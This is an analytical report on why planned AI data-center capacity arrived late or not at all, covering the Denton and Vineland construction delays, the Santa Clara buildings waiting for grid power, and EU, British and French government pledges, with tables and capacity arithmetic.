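Two late buildings could therefore explain most of the shortfall, if Microsoft books the contract as a finance lease at close to its full value. That assumption is generous, and other partners were late too.

### Has the customer, the site or the demand gone?

Most of the sites that Microsoft released in 2025 seem to have lost only their customer, as the 900 MW expansion at Abilene later did. It would have been wrong to subtract the 2 GW covered by lapsed letters from a national forecast, or to count the new tenants' plans for the same sites as additional capacity.

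Microsoft's freeze on its own construction got less attention than the cancelled leases but probably did more to reduce the capacity available in 2025 and 2026, because a landlord can find another tenant for an empty site, while only Microsoft could finish its own buildings. Microsoft's plans no longer included the demand it had expected, and although that demand came back, the capacity arrived late.

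The Loughton site failed, so a forecaster should remove its 50 MW from projected 2027 capacity unless Nscale finds another source of power. The forecaster should not cut Microsoft's projected demand for computing by the same amount, because Microsoft will presumably look for the capacity elsewhere. At Childress, only the dates have changed, and the customer, site and demand remain.

Nscale's 700 MW in Texas is harder to classify, because Microsoft may have turned it down over cost, doubts about the schedule or a change in its own needs. The best evidence would be who leases the site next. Anthropic is one possibility, since it agreed in August to spend $45 billion over six years on computing from Nscale.

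## Construction that ran late: Denton, Texas, and the Nebius site in New Jersey

Like IREN's late buildings at Childress, two slightly older projects with better-documented delays had customers with signed contracts. In Denton, Texas, the Bitcoin mining company Core Scientific was converting a mine into a data center for CoreWeave. In Vineland, New Jersey, the French developer DataOne was building one for Nebius. Both projects had money and a construction crew but fell far short of their targets for the end of 2025.

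### Denton and the 250 MW target

Core Scientific stopped building at Denton in 2022, when it filed for bankruptcy. By November 2024 it was solvent again, and CoreWeave had contracted for about 500 MW of IT power across several Core Scientific sites. Core Scientific estimated that the contracts could bring in $8.7 billion over 12 years. CoreWeave was paying for the conversion work. Denton had a head start because the mine already had a grid connection, which takes longer to get than anything else at most sites.

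On 6 November 2024 Core Scientific told investors that it would begin delivering capacity by the end of June 2025. Its chief executive, Adam Sullivan, saw the supply chain as the main risk to the schedule, according to the transcript in MarketBeat's *Core Scientific Q3 2024 Earnings Report* (2024). He was watching generators, switchboards and static transfer switches, which move a load from one power source to another almost instantly.

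Local records already pointed to a later finish. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2024) lists a completion date of 29 December 2025 for the $635 million conversion. The Energy Mag's *Core Converts Denton Bitcoin Mine to HPC, Secures Expansion Capacity* (2024) cites a Dallas Morning News report that the first buildings might not be ready until late 2025.

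On 26 February 2025, Core Scientific made its first revision, lowering the capacity it expected to deliver to CoreWeave by the end of the year from about 286 MW to about 250 MW. The 250 MW covered all of CoreWeave's sites with Core Scientific, including 16.5 MW already running in Austin, although Knuhtsen and colleagues discuss it under the heading of Denton. Sullivan described the change as one 40 MW building moving into early 2026.

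His explanation in AllMind AI's *CORZ Q4 2024 Earnings Call* (2025) involved permits, design and equipment. CoreWeave had just ordered another 70 MW at Denton, and one site, presumably Denton, needed new permits for its expansion. Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems required changes to the buildings. Some equipment was so scarce that Core Scientific redesigned other sites around what it could get in time, and then had to reconfirm those sites' permits.

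On the May earnings call in MarketBeat's *Core Scientific Q1 2025 Earnings Report* (2025), Core Scientific said it had broken ground in January, had more than 600 contractors at Denton and had secured all the equipment it needed for 2025. It promised 8 MW that month and 40 MW more by the end of June. The 8 MW, 3% of the campus, arrived in May, so the company did begin delivery in the first half of 2025.

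Heavy rain and wind stopped contractors from pouring concrete over the summer and delayed work by about 60 days, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in The Energy Mag's *Weather Disruptions Delay CoreWeave, Core Scientific AI Data Center in Texas* (2025). Core Scientific also blamed weather and construction in its quarterly filing, and Knuhtsen and colleagues suspect that an exploding transformer added to the delay. Their satellite image from 29 October showed several buildings with no chillers, the machines that remove heat from the cooling system, so with two months left Denton was clearly going to be late.

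Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Denton TX* dates the deliveries as follows:

| Date | IT power delivered at Denton | Share of July 2026 capacity |
|---|---|---|
| End of May 2025 | 8 MW | 3% |
| End of December 2025 | 67 MW | 26% |
| Early March 2026 | 131 MW | 50% |
| Early July 2026 | 262 MW | 100% |

The campus was about six months late relative to the completion date in the state register. The summer weather caused about two months of the delay, and permits, redesign and equipment presumably caused most of the rest. An eighth building should add another 20 MW in May 2027.

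The share delivered on time is harder to calculate, because in May Core Scientific said only that Denton would supply a significant portion of the 250 MW. Denton's part can't have been more than:

250 MW − 16.5 MW (Austin) = 233.5 MW

The 67 MW running at the end of the year was therefore at least 29% of what Core Scientific had planned for Denton. The company as a whole did better. Rallies' *Core Scientific Energizes 350MW, Secures 590MW CoreWeave Build for Early 2027 Completion*, a short summary of the company's next results, gives about 350 MW energized and nearly 200 MW billing. The energized capacity exceeded Core Scientific's target by about 100 MW, but the billing capacity was about 80% of the target. Billing is the better measure because some of the energized capacity was still being commissioned and CoreWeave wasn't yet paying for it.

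### A small revenue cut and a large spending cut

CoreWeave told investors about the delay on 10 November 2025. Its chief executive, Michael Intrator, blamed a third-party developer and wouldn't say whether it was Core Scientific, which CoreWeave had failed to buy that autumn. The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Deploys 16,000 GPUs at Delayed Texas Data Center for OpenAI* (2026) identifies the late site as Denton.

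CoreWeave cut its 2025 revenue forecast from $5.15–5.35 billion to $5.05–5.15 billion, a 3% drop at the midpoint, Fortune (2025) reported. It also cut its capital spending forecast from $20–23 billion to $12–14 billion, a 40% drop at the midpoint. Asianet Newsable reports that CoreWeave attributed the spending cut mainly to the same delay.

The two cuts differ so much because of accounting. CoreWeave counts equipment as capital spending only when it enters service. Until then, it records the cost as construction in progress, which grew by $2.8 billion in the third quarter to $6.9 billion. CoreWeave expected most of the missing capital spending to be in that account at the end of the year, so most of the 40% cut was a postponement, as Microsoft's smaller cut a year later apparently was too. The revenue cut was smaller because the late capacity would have earned money for only a few weeks of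 2025. The customer also agreed to move the contract's start and end dates, which preserved the contract's full value.

Intrator said in the same call, transcribed in AllMind AI's *Q3 2025 CoreWeave Inc Earnings Call*, that there was plenty of electricity. CoreWeave lacked "powered shell", meaning finished buildings with electricity and cooling ready for a tenant's computers. He expected to make up nearly all of the delay in the first quarter of 2026. But Denton was only half finished in early March, so the recovery was also late, by up to a quarter.

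Getting the chips running also took time. In January 2026 CoreWeave had more than 16,000 running at Denton. Nscale's plans for Loughton imply 2.2 kW per chip, and at that rate the Denton chips would need about 35 MW, roughly half the power Core Scientific had delivered by then.

### Four months to build in New Jersey

DataOne is responsible for building the Vineland site, which Nebius rents. Nebius describes the site as a build-to-suit and says that a local company, Northeast Precast, leads construction while Nebius installs the servers. In March 2025 DataOne's chief executive published targets for the first 100 MW, which Nebius later repeated. The first 50 MW building was to take four months, although DataOne had never built a data center in the United States.

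| Target | Promised | Reached | Slip | Ready on the promised date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 MW | July 2025 | About October 2025 | 3 months | 0 |
| 50 MW | September 2025 | January or February 2026 | 4 to 5 months | 0 |
| 100 MW | End of 2025 | Not by mid-July 2026 | Over 6 months | About 25 MW, or 25% |

The dates up to February come from Knuhtsen and colleagues, who combined DataOne's public statements with satellite images. Epoch AI's *Microsoft-Nebius New Jersey* still put the site at 50 MW in July 2026.

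DataOne acknowledged the first delay in June 2025 and moved delivery to August. In September an executive wrote that the whole 50 MW building was about to be delivered and that a four-month schedule had stretched to six because a few suppliers were late. Satellite images from that month show the first chillers, enough for 25 MW, going onto the roof. In mid-December, crews were still installing the rest.

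The shell went up very quickly. Precast concrete helps because a factory can make the wall panels while crews prepare the ground, and a crane then lifts them into place. The mechanical and electrical work is harder to speed up. Pipes, cables, switchgear and chillers come from many suppliers and have to be installed roughly in order, so one late delivery can hold up several trades.

Commissioning comes after that. Engineers test each machine, then run the whole system with heaters in place of the computers, and cut the power on purpose to check that the backup takes over. If something fails, they fix it and repeat the test. This can go on for months after the building looks finished from outside.

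### Slow work or an impossible date?

Knuhtsen and colleagues still congratulate DataOne and Nebius, because 10 to 11 months from announcement to 50 MW is very fast for the industry. The original promise was odd because DataOne had allowed less time for the entire building than the 150 days Epoch AI assumes for the interior alone.

Vineland earned that praise for its speed once building began in earnest, but it wasn't exceptional from start to finish. Epoch AI dates the first land clearing there to the end of May 2024, almost ten months before DataOne published its targets. The first 50 MW took about 20 months from then. Abilene's first building, with twice that capacity, took 16 months.

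Denton took about 18 months to go from groundbreaking to 262 MW, at the fast end of Song and colleagues' range for building a data center. Its delay, too, came more from an unrealistic schedule than from slow construction.

Knuhtsen and colleagues attribute both delays to inexperience. Bad weather, late suppliers and failed equipment are common on building sites, and an experienced developer allows time for them. Core Scientific had already delivered 16 MW to CoreWeave in Austin 30 days early, but that was a small job in a leased data center and was probably a poor guide to how long a 260 MW conversion would take.

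Nebius and Microsoft signed a $17.4 billion contract in September 2025, when DataOne was already behind schedule. The contract divides the capacity into nine tranches. Nebius delivered the first in November 2025 and the second in February 2026, and Cleanview's *Nebius Vineland* reports that Nebius described both as on time. The building was months late by DataOne's original schedule, but the Microsoft contract set a more realistic one, which these deliveries met.

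### Generators without permits

Vineland's later tranches depend on electricity the site didn't have. The local utility supplies only about 5 MW, and DataOne planned to generate the rest with 36 gas engines totalling about 400 MW. DataOne's air permit stalled at the state's environmental department, which asked whether the data center and a neighbouring Corning glass plant were under common control. If the state treated them as one source of pollution, the project would face a stricter federal review that could add one or two years. New Jersey can also refuse such permits outright in poor or mostly minority communities that already carry a heavy environmental burden, such as Vineland.

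In January 2026 the whole 300 MW site was still due for completion that year, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A massive and controversial AI data center is under construction* (2026) reported. In May Nebius gave up on the engines and ordered fuel cells from Bloom Energy, much as Oracle had done in New Mexico a month earlier. The order covers 328 MW installed, of which about 250 MW is guaranteed. At the PUE of 1.4 that Epoch AI uses for the site, the guaranteed power would support:

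250 MW ÷ 1.4 ≈ 180 MW of IT power

So the full 300 MW of IT power would need a good deal more than this order.

The city issued two stop-construction orders because it believed that work on the fuel cells and a liquefied natural gas tank had begun without its approval, according to WHYY's *City of Vineland, N.J. issues stop-work order to parts of data center*. WHYY's *Vineland planning board approves 2nd phase of 300-megawatt data center plan* reports that the planning board did approve a site plan that included both.

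Meanwhile DataOne was running generators that had no permits. State inspectors noticed them on 29 July 2026, according to Truthdig's *Major East Coast Data Center Accused of Violating Federal Law*. The next month, reporters flew a thermal drone over the site and saw at least 45 of 62 generators running, according to Floodlight's *One of East Coast’s largest data centers accused of ‘violating federal law’*. DataOne said it was committed to meeting all permitting requirements but did not address the generators.

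In September regulators fined DataOne $1 million. If Microsoft's nine tranches are of equal value, the first two bring Nebius about $2 million a day, so a fine of that size is unlikely to make anyone wait for a permit. ServerNews reported in November that Aterio estimates about 140 MW of the capacity DataOne is building for Nebius in New Jersey may slip into 2027. Aterio blames missing permits, first for the generators and then for the fuel cells. In March, Nebius had told the Financial Times that it expected to deliver the remaining tranches on schedule.

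### What a satellite can see

Much of the evidence about both sites comes from overhead images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains what to look for. Air-cooled chillers are boxes with grids of small fans, visible clearly only in very sharp images. Backup generators are thin rectangles without fans, set in regular rows beside the main hall. A substation usually has visible transformers and steel frames.

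Chillers are the most useful of these because they limit how much computing a building can do. At Vineland, Epoch AI counted about 30 in April 2026 and estimated that they supported 50 MW of IT power, or about 1.7 MW each. By July several more were on the ground, but they didn't look connected, so Epoch AI left its estimate at 50 MW.

A building designed for rooftop chillers can't run at full load without them, so the missing chillers in the October image of Denton were enough to predict a missed deadline. Installed chillers are weaker evidence, because the building may still lack a working switchboard, a supply of electricity or any computers, none of which can be seen through a roof. Some designs also put the chillers or the substation indoors, and a power plant may be miles away. At Denton, a substation was little evidence of progress, because the site had been a Bitcoin mine.

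Vineland shows that a site's cooling capacity can far exceed what its computers are using. Cleanview describes a January 2026 image showing 32 cooling units on the roof and no gas engines on the site. In March, a month after Nebius delivered its second tranche, the analysis firm SynMax found no heat coming from the building in thermal images. Fifty megawatts of computers should give off plenty of heat, so they were probably idle or running lightly when the satellite passed. The 25 MW credited to the site in December 2025 is also an estimate of its cooling capacity, and the computers may have been drawing much less.

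## Finished data-center buildings without power in Santa Clara

The developers at Denton and Vineland finished late. In Santa Clara, California, two developers finished their buildings but couldn't get enough electricity to run them. Gittelsohn and Ma (2025) reported for Bloomberg in *Data centers in Nvidia’s hometown stand empty awaiting power* that the buildings might sit empty for years because the city's utility, Silicon Valley Power, wasn't ready to supply them. One belongs to Digital Realty, which owns more than 300 data centers, and the other to Stack Infrastructure, one of the developers of Project Jupiter. Together they would have 96 MW of IT power, slightly less than a single building at Abilene. They are meant mainly for cloud customers who need computers nearby.

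### Two empty buildings

| | Digital Realty (SJC37) | Stack (SVY02A) |
|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 430,000 square feet | 551,000 square feet |
| Planned IT power | 48 MW | 48 MW |
| Early application | June 2019 | 2021 |
| Shell finished | Probably August 2024 | By October 2024 |
| Power secured by late 2025 | Some, amount undisclosed | 12 MW |
| Remaining power expected | 2028, or earlier if possible | By the end of 2027 |
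| Status in late 2026 | No announced start-up | No announced start-up |

The six years cited in press reports about the Digital Realty building run from the start of the project, not the end of construction. The California Energy Commission's *Decision* dates the application for its backup generators to 28 June 2019. The only source for a completion date is *When Infrastructure Can’t Keep Pace*, by the pseudonymous writer D.T. Frankly, which reports that the city marked the building permit as final in August 2024. If that is right, the shell had stood empty for about 15 months when Bloomberg wrote about it and about 28 months by December 2026. GovTech's *Silicon Valley’s AI Boom Hits a Wall*, a reprint from the San Francisco Chronicle, describes a finished exterior with no equipment inside.

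Digital Realty told Bloomberg that it was working with the utility to obtain "the remaining power" for the full 48 MW by the end of 2025, which implies it had already secured part of the supply. The company probably meant that it would have an agreement by then rather than the electricity itself, since the utility's upgrade was due in 2028.

Two of the eight data halls in Stack's building may have been empty for lack of a customer, and only the other six for lack of power. According to STACK Infrastructure's *SVY02A Silicon Valley* (2024), a brochure for prospective tenants, the utility had committed 12 MW, enough for two halls, and Stack planned to fit out the first 6 MW once a customer signed. datacenterHawk's directory entry, *STACK Infrastructure · SVY02A*, lists the building as speculative, meaning that Stack built it without a tenant, and as not yet leased. Stack wouldn't discuss leasing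 with Bloomberg, and in August 2026 it was still offering tours and all 48 MW on its website.

Council member Cox called the Bloomberg report a "hit job" that damaged Santa Clara's reputation, according to The Silicon Valley Voice. But the utility's own presentations confirm that it has been short of capacity since 2021.

### Where the power runs short

High-voltage lines bring electricity to the Santa Clara utility's receiving stations, which lower the voltage and feed a 60-kilovolt network within the city. A substation at a large data center then lowers the voltage again. Developers pay for that substation, and Stack's is rated at 90 MVA, enough for up to about 90 MW, according to STACK Infrastructure's *SVY04* (2022). A substation of any size is little use if the lines and receiving stations that supply it have no spare capacity.

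The utility's peak demand is about 740 MW, and it expects 1,300 MW within five to ten years. At its highest, the Digital Realty building alone could draw 80 MW of facility power, according to the California Energy Commission. That is 11% of the city's current peak. Procos (2026), in *AI Energy Impacts*, a presentation to state legislators by the utility's director, counts 58 data centers that use 55% of the city's power. Their average draw is therefore roughly:

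740 MW × 0.55 ÷ 58 ≈ 7 MW

Most new data centers request 50 to 99 MW, so each could need as much power as seven to fourteen of the existing ones.

A new power line takes much longer to complete than a data center. According to Procos, work on a forecast that would justify a new line from Newark, across the county border, began in June 2020. California's grid operator approved the line in March 2022, chose the developer LS Power to build it in March 2023, and doubled its planned capacity to 1,000 MW in November 2024. State regulators approved it in March 2026, and LS Power broke ground that May. The company expects to finish in mid-2028, eight years after work on the forecast began, with about six of those years spent on preparation.

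Short lines aren't much faster to complete. The utility began planning a 2.24-mile line between two of its receiving stations in July 2021, spent more than two years acquiring the rights to cross other people's land, and expects to finish in March 2028. Construction accounts for about 19 months of that time. A developer that starts its building when planning for the line begins will therefore finish years before the line is ready.

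### A 2028 upgrade that runs into 2029

In November 2025 the utility told Bloomberg that its $450 million upgrade was on schedule for completion in 2028. Two months later, Procos showed legislators a cost of over $459 million on his slides but said about $570 million in his remarks, as the American Public Power Association reports. The figure on the slides matches the cost of four projects on a City of Santa Clara fact sheet, including estimated tariffs. The first four rows below show those projects. The dates come from Silicon Valley Power's *System Expansion Plan Update* (2026), published in July.

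| Project | Estimated cost | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|
| Northern Receiving Station | $155.6 million | Second quarter of 2028 |
| Scott Receiving Station | $122.7 million | Mid-2029 |
| Kifer Receiving Station | $129.8 million | Mid-2029 |
| Line from Northern to Kifer | $51 million | March 2028 |
| Line from Newark to Northern | $959 million | Mid-2028 |
| Line from San Jose to Northern | $150–200 million | June 2030 |

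LS Power is building the last two lines, which together cost about twice as much as the city's own programme. The total cost of supplying these buildings is therefore well above $450 million.

The programme as a whole now looks unlikely to be finished in 2028. In an earlier edition of Silicon Valley Power's *System Expansion Plan Update*, the Scott station was due to be finished in the first quarter of 2029, and that date has since slipped by about a quarter. The delay may matter less to customers than it seems, because the new 60-kilovolt equipment at Scott and Kifer is due by the end of 2028, and the remaining months are for closing out the project and demolishing the old stations.

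Late equipment could delay the work. The utility estimated lead times of 89 to 176 weeks for circuit breakers and expects the last ones to arrive in the fourth quarter of 2027, half a year after it needs them. It also had to plan work on the Northern station around the 2026 World Cup, presumably because the city's stadium hosted matches.

### Rationing by steps

Until 2021, Silicon Valley Power gave developers "will serve" letters, which promised a supply. It now warns applicants that capacity is limited, studies how each new load would affect the system, and signs a *substation agreement* that usually raises the customer's allowance in steps over several years. The steps depend on how much the utility thinks its network can carry at each date.

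This lets several customers start small instead of making most wait while one receives its full supply. But Procos told legislators that the steps don't always suit customers. A landlord such as Digital Realty or Stack needs to tell a prospective tenant how much power the building will have in four or five years, and the tenant may want all of it at once. By late 2023 the utility had approved 13 data centers for service and would have had to almost double in size to supply them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Will CA AB 50 and SB 410 Actually Result in Faster Electric* (2023). Another 15 were seeking service.

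Digital Realty applied two years before the utility stopped issuing the letters, so it may not have expected such a long wait. Stack sought planning approval in the same year the utility stopped issuing them. It is harder to know what either company expected when it started construction, because their agreements with the utility aren't public.

There are good reasons to finish a shell early in any case. Digital Realty's fully equipped American data centers cost about $13.3 million per megawatt on average, and the shell accounts for 20 to 25% of that. For 48 MW:

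- Fully equipped building: 48 × $13.3 million ≈ $640 million
- Shell alone: 20 to 25% of this ≈ $130 million to $160 million

At 6% interest, the money tied up in an idle shell would cost $8 million to $10 million a year, compared with $38 million for a fully equipped building. Costs are higher in Silicon Valley, but the ratio explains why a developer might build the shell first and install the equipment later. Waiting also avoids installing cooling that may not suit a future tenant's chips.

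A finished shell can open soon after the power arrives, which appeals to tenants in a market with almost no vacant space. Building early may also help a developer keep its place in the utility's plans, although there is no public evidence that Silicon Valley Power favours customers who have already built. A Digital Realty spokesman told Bloomberg that the company is sometimes "a little early" but "typically not late".

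The utility and its customers would each prefer the other to spend first. The utility worries that it will build for customers who then leave, so it charges them a fee towards the expansion. It is also considering stricter letters of credit, which are bank guarantees, so that a customer who drops out halfway still pays something.

### How many buildings are like this?

There seems to be no public count of finished data-center capacity that lacks power. Two buildings in Santa Clara, where the grid is unusually crowded, can't show how common the problem is elsewhere.

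Most of the other well-known cases involve waiting for power, not finished buildings. Gittelsohn and Ma mention a complaint in which Amazon alleged that a utility owned by Berkshire Hathaway had denied it sufficient power for four data centers in Oregon. This is only Amazon's side of the dispute, and it doesn't establish how many of the buildings were complete. Northern Virginia also has long waits for a connection, but developers who know this can delay construction. Vineland is more similar to Santa Clara, but DataOne ran generators there, so the building had power.

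Vacancy rates don't show how many finished buildings lack power. Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, relays the property broker CBRE's figures of 10.9 GW of capacity and a 1.4% vacancy rate for the main American markets in the first half of 2026. Vacancy measures space without a tenant, and whether a building has a tenant doesn't establish whether it has power.

CBRE put Silicon Valley's capacity at 484.4 MW in June 2025, only 25.2 MW more than a year earlier. If Digital Realty finished its shell in August 2024, CBRE can't have added the full 48 MW then unless other capacity closed. Leaving out a building without power is sensible, but analysts who count finished buildings from satellite images would have added it. A count of energized capacity should include none of it until the computers can run. The two Santa Clara buildings equal a fifth of CBRE's total for the region, so the counting method matters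 a lot. Epoch AI looks for cooling equipment, so its method would probably have excluded the Digital Realty shell.

Databases built from announcements and permits have trouble with such buildings too. Stack's appears in several forms:

| Source | Capacity | Status |
|---|---|---|
| STACK Infrastructure, 2024 brochure | 48 MW | 12 MW ready to lease |
| datacenterHawk | 42 MW | Under construction, not leased |
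| Cleanview, one entry | 48 MW | Operating |
| Cleanview, another entry | 62 MW | Planned for 2028 |

Cleanview lists a 48 MW "operating" data center and a 62 MW "planned" one with the same floor area and the same nine acres, so the two entries almost certainly describe one building. The 62 MW may be facility power and the 48 MW IT load, which would give a plausible PUE of 1.29. Adding the entries together gives 110 MW and makes 48 MW appear to be running already. The firmest figure for late 2025 was 12 MW of committed power, in a building whose halls were empty.

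### Getting some power sooner

The simplest remedy is to open part of the building. Stack could run two halls on its 12 MW, and datacenterHawk's *Digital Realty · SJC37* projects 8 MW from the first stage of construction there, a sixth of the planned total. A partial opening brings in some rent, but the owner still has to pay for a building several times larger than it can use. It also doesn't help a tenant that needs 48 MW in one place by a fixed date. Microsoft left Loughton when the grid there couldn't meet its schedule.

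Large data centers already have generators, and the plans for the Digital Realty site include 33 diesel units with a combined capacity of 98 MW, more than the building would ever draw. But the developer proposed them exclusively for backup, and using them as the main supply until grid power arrives would presumably require new approvals. Diesel is also expensive and dirty. In October 2026 Santa Clara's council told its staff to prioritize tighter air-pollution rules for new data centers, according to KQED's *Santa Clara, California’s Capital of Data Centers, Weighs More Regulations* (2026).

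Fuel cells pollute less, and Santa Clara's council has approved an agreement with Bloom Energy for 20 MW of them at an Amazon data center, as Alexander reports in *SVP Makes Deal With Amazon To Power Data Center*. A similar plant could supply nearly half the IT power of either empty building. It would still need gas, space and permits, and its owner would want to recover the cost even if the grid connection came a few years later.

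The utility is also trying to get more out of the existing grid. It is replacing the wires on 2.62 miles of its northwestern loop, with a tentative date of early 2027. PG&E, whose lines bring power to the city, is installing devices to control how power flows through its network, which it expected to switch on in early December 2026. A battery due this year can supply 44 MW for four hours. That helps with short peaks, but the battery can't power a data center around the clock because it has to recharge.

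*Flexible connections* take advantage of the same short peaks. A data center gets power earlier and agrees to cut its use when the grid is strained. In April 2026 Silicon Valley Power and the software company Emerald AI announced a trial at a data center where Nvidia runs AI computing, according to the City of Santa Clara's *Silicon Valley Power and Emerald AI Launch Pilot* (2026). When the utility sends a signal, the software reduces the site's power use while protecting the most important jobs. The utility hopes the results will help it plan earlier stages of supply for other customers. Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, reports that developers more widely are turning to flexibility and to technologies they once found too unwieldy.

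The trial uses a data center that already has power, so it can't yet show that flexibility will allow an empty one to open. Flexibility may also be difficult in Santa Clara. The national estimate of 76 GW of room for flexible users assumes that they cut their annual power use by the equivalent of only about 22 hours at full load. Data centers use more than half of Santa Clara's power and run day and night, so the city's demand probably stays close to its peak for many more hours than that. Some tenants, such as high-frequency traders, pay for a location in Silicon Valley because they need answers within microseconds, and are unlikely to accept slower service on a hot afternoon.

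## Government pledges in Europe and the Gulf

In Santa Clara, the utility and its customers each wanted the other to spend first. Governments that announce AI data centers argue that they can break this kind of standoff. When developers, grid companies and lenders cannot safely commit alone, a ministry can change what they expect of one another by naming a site, promising a connection and bringing in investors.

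Take a developer that must spend €50 million on land, design and deposits before it knows whether a site will get power, and that would gain €500 million if it did. With a 5% chance of power, the developer expects to lose €25 million. If a government pledge raises the chance to 30%, it expects to gain €100 million:

- Without the pledge: 0.05 × €500 million − €50 million = −€25 million
- With the pledge: 0.30 × €500 million − €50 million = +€100 million

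The argument is sound only if the pledge makes the capacity more likely to be built, and politicians gain from announcing one whether it does or not. A pledge's effect depends largely on what the government controls. Abu Dhabi's rulers control the land, the power supply and the company building their campus, while the European Commission controls none of these and has to invite bids.

### The EU's gigafactories

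European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced the AI gigafactories at a summit in Paris in February 2025. She set aside €20 billion of a planned €200 billion AI investment drive for four sites, each with about 100,000 advanced chips. In April the Commission raised the number of sites to as many as five and invited expressions of interest. By the June deadline it had received 76, which proposed 60 sites in 16 countries and at least 3 million chips.

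At the 2.2 kW per chip implied by Nscale's plans for Loughton, 3 million chips would need about 6.6 GW of IT power. But an expression of interest does not commit a group to build, and groups could submit one without a customer or a grid connection. There were also more proposals than sites, so some sites must have appeared in more than one proposal, like the duplicate requests in the Texas queue. The resulting list of possible bidders helps the Commission design a call, but it is weak evidence of future capacity.

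The EU then had to change the law, because the rules of its supercomputing body, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, did not provide for gigafactories. Member states gave the amendment final approval in January 2026. It lets the EU pay up to 17% of the capital cost of the computing equipment if the participating countries contribute at least as much. The Commission had planned to open the formal call in the last quarter of 2025 but did not open it until 30 July 2026.

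The plan had grown to seven sites by then. McNeil (2026), in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, reports that the Commission was offering €10 billion of public money and hoped to attract another €20 billion from private investors. According to Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, only about €1 billion of the public money was committed when the call opened. The rest of it presumably depends on national governments and later EU budgets.

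Even the full €30 billion looks too small for the chips. Each gigafactory is to have at least 100,000, so seven would need:

700,000 × 2.2 kW ≈ 1.5 GW of IT power

At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, that capacity would cost about $59 billion, or €51 billion at the exchange rate McNeil uses. The budget covers a little under 60% of this. Bidders could close the gap by installing chips in stages, choosing cheaper ones, raising more private money than the Commission expects, or building fewer sites, since the call is for "up to" seven. A reasonable starting estimate of the pledge's capacity is therefore nearer 0.9 GW than 1.5 GW, and it would be lower if the private money does not arrive.

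In November 2026 von der Leyen was still describing the seven sites as a plan. *欧盟委员会主席：计划斥资300亿欧元在欧洲建设七座人工智能超级工厂* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, gives the cost as about €30 billion and adds her estimate that technological sovereignty would take at least €500 billion in total. The €500 billion is an estimate of need that nobody has pledged, so it does not belong in any pipeline total.

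The EU's 19 *AI factories*, spread from Finland to Spain, are separate from the gigafactories, and their capacity does not count towards the gigafactory pledge. They are smaller and mostly grew out of public supercomputing centers. McNeil reports that a gigafactory would be roughly four times as powerful as the data centers now running. Seven gigafactories would therefore add about as much computing as 28 AI factories, which fits the Commission's claim that they would more than double the existing total. The EU chose the last six AI factories only in October 2025, so some were probably still installing their machines when the call opened.

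If the Commission chose the winners at the start of 2027 and construction took the usual 18 to 36 months, the first gigafactories would open between mid-2028 and early 2030. These dates assume that the sites already have a grid connection arranged. A new connection in Amsterdam takes about ten years, so a bidder there without one arranged could not meet them.

### Britain's AI Growth Zones

The British government mainly offered places to build, rather than money. In January 2025 it announced *AI Growth Zones*, areas where data centers would get help with planning permission and grid connections. Within months it had received more than 200 expressions of interest. In July 2025 it said the country would need at least 6 GW of AI-capable data-center capacity by 2030, and that it wanted each zone to supply at least 500 MW.

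The first zone was Culham, in Oxfordshire, the headquarters of the UK Atomic Energy Authority. The government spoke of a data center there that would start at 100 MW and could grow to 500 MW. Culham was a sensible choice because the authority already held the land, and the site had a strong grid connection from JET, a fusion experiment that closed in 2023. But JET drew power in short bursts, and a connection designed for bursts can't necessarily supply the same power all day.

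When the government named Culham, it had not yet found a private developer for the site. The designation provided a site and improved the prospects for permits and power, but it supplied no anchor tenant, financing or equipment orders. A forecaster who added 500 MW for Culham in January 2025 would have been counting a possible later phase of a project that nobody had yet agreed to build.

The North East zone, announced in September 2025, started from a stronger position because it had named companies. It covers Cobalt Park, near Newcastle, and a site near Blyth, and the government said it could attract up to £30 billion. But the investment firm Blackstone had announced its £10 billion plan for the Blyth site a year earlier. The £30 billion appears to include that plan. If so, a third of it had already been announced. A zone can still speed up a project that was already planned, but adding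 the zone's capacity to the project's would count the project twice.

A start-up called Britishvolt had earlier planned a £3.8 billion battery factory on the Blyth site. The government announced the factory and offered about £100 million towards it, on condition that construction reached certain milestones. Britishvolt never reached them, so the government didn't pay the money, and the company collapsed in January 2023 without completing the factory.

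**Stargate UK.** OpenAI announced a British branch of Stargate in the same week as the North East zone, with Nvidia and with Nscale, the neocloud behind the Loughton site that Microsoft later left. Cobalt Park was to be one of several locations. OpenAI said it would "explore" taking up to 8,000 chips in the first quarter of 2026 and might expand to 31,000 over time. At 2.2 kW per chip:

- First stage: 8,000 × 2.2 kW ≈ 18 MW
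- Possible expansion: 31,000 × 2.2 kW ≈ 68 MW

Even the expanded version would need less IT power than one of the eight buildings at Abilene. Its name and its announcement during a state visit by President Trump made it sound much larger.

OpenAI put Stargate UK on hold in April 2026, just after the quarter in which the first chips were due. It blamed energy costs and regulation, and said it would go ahead when conditions allowed long-term investment. Zone status can speed up planning decisions and grid connections, but electricity is a continuing expense for a data center, and British industrial prices are among the highest in Europe. The government had already promised cheaper power for zones in Scotland and northern England from 2027, which was too late for a project meant to start in early 2026.

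OpenAI had only committed to exploring the purchase, so the pause probably broke no contract. The pause slightly lowers national capacity forecasts that used the chip numbers, but greatly lowers any that assumed a British site on the scale of Abilene.

### France's €109 billion

On the eve of the February 2025 summit, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI and compared it, relative to the country's size, to Stargate in the United States. Nearly all the money was to come from private companies and foreign funds. The United Arab Emirates pledged the largest part, €30 billion to €50 billion for a campus of up to 1 GW, and the Canadian investment firm Brookfield pledged €20 billion by 2030.

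The total looks more precise than it is. The range for the Emirati part alone spans €20 billion, almost a fifth of the €109 billion. The pledges also cover different periods, and some include chips while others don't. At Epoch AI's estimates, €109 billion (about $124 billion) would pay for:

- About 3.3 GW of IT power with chips included
- About 10 GW of land, buildings and utility works alone

An investment total is weak evidence of data-center capacity, even if every investor spends what it pledged. It becomes useful once someone can link it to a specific site.

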